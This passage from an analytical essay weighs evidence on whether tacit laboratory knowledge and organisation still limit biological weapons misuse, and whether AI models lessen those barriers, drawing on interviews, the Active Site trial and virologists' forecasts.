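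A third interviewee disagreed completely and thought that tacit knowledge had not been a high barrier even 20 or 30 years ago. This person distrusted the source of the claim that it was, a book whose author had interviewed many former Soviet weapons scientists, because such people naturally like to say that only someone with their special skills could have done the work. The criticism is reasonable but limited, since former weapons scientists have much less motive to invent failures and bad management than to exaggerate their skill.

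The historical evidence is also weak because it comes mostly from states, and much of it concerns agents that do not spread from person to person, so the attackers had to do all the spreading themselves. Esvelt's argument is about trained people releasing contagious viruses, where the disease would do most of the harm after a small release. The historians and Esvelt can therefore both be right about their own cases. The history does not settle how hard it would be for a skilled person to misuse a contagious virus, and Esvelt's figures do not show that a novice could.

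AI-safety writers reply that models now supply some of the missing skill. A model can suggest why an experiment failed, which beginners used to learn from a supervisor, and the best models outscore virologists on written questions of this kind. The Active Site trial found no significant benefit, which supports the historians' view of hands-on skill in 2025. But newer models give better advice, so it is unclear how long that view will hold.

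Participants worked alone, so the trial did not test the historians' other barrier, organisation. It does not show whether a model could keep a long project on course or replace an experienced colleague. Working alone may be easier because there are no quarrelling departments to manage, but an individual also has no team to learn from. A trial in which small groups worked through a long, harmless project, with and without AI, would test this part of the argument much better.

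The roundtable's participants included people on both sides. They agreed that tacit knowledge still limits what AI can add, and the Federation's report warns policymakers not to assume that impressive answers from a model will work in a laboratory, or that the present obstacles will last. One of Franz and Alexanian's interviewees argued against relying on history, pointing out that before 1945, estimates based on conventional explosives gave no idea of what an atomic bomb could do. The comparison shows that precedent can mislead, but gives no reason to think precedent is misleading now.

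### How widely practitioners hold these views

Most of the evidence on how common each opinion is comes from individuals. The 156 signatories of the 2023 commentary are the largest group, and the journal editors among them show that the defence of virus research was not a fringe position. But the signatories chose to sign, so their number does not show what other virologists think, and the commentary was not about AI.

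The 14 interviews show the range of opinion better than its distribution, because 80,000 Hours chose the interviewees and spoke to them early in the chatbot era. Two interviewees stressed the difficulty of making a weapon and one denied it, a difference too small to mean anything. In the instalment on AI, one interviewee complained that people from technology had long oversimplified how easy it is to misuse biology. Another thought many people in biosecurity were not really thinking about AI.

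The forecasts for the Active Site trial roughly indicate what working virologists believe about beginners. The virologists greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed without AI, so they evidently did not see basic laboratory skill as a great obstacle. Their view is closer to Esvelt's than to the historians'. But the forecasts were about harmless exercises in a well-equipped laboratory, and a virologist could give the same answer while believing that a weapon is far beyond a beginner's ability.

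Citations and acknowledgements show that the sceptics' work has reached the AI-safety side. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley was consulted for GovAI's paper on bioterrorism, and the Federation's report cites Lentzos and her colleagues on the role of tacit knowledge. Two examples are too few to establish a pattern, and neither shows that anyone changed their mind.

The most widely shared view among the 14 interviewees, expressed by four of them, was that newcomers to biosecurity, or the effective altruism movement in particular, paid too little attention to people already working on the problem. One said that much of the best work came from people most of the movement's members had never heard of. Another advised newcomers to talk to people, because most of the field's knowledge is still not written down.
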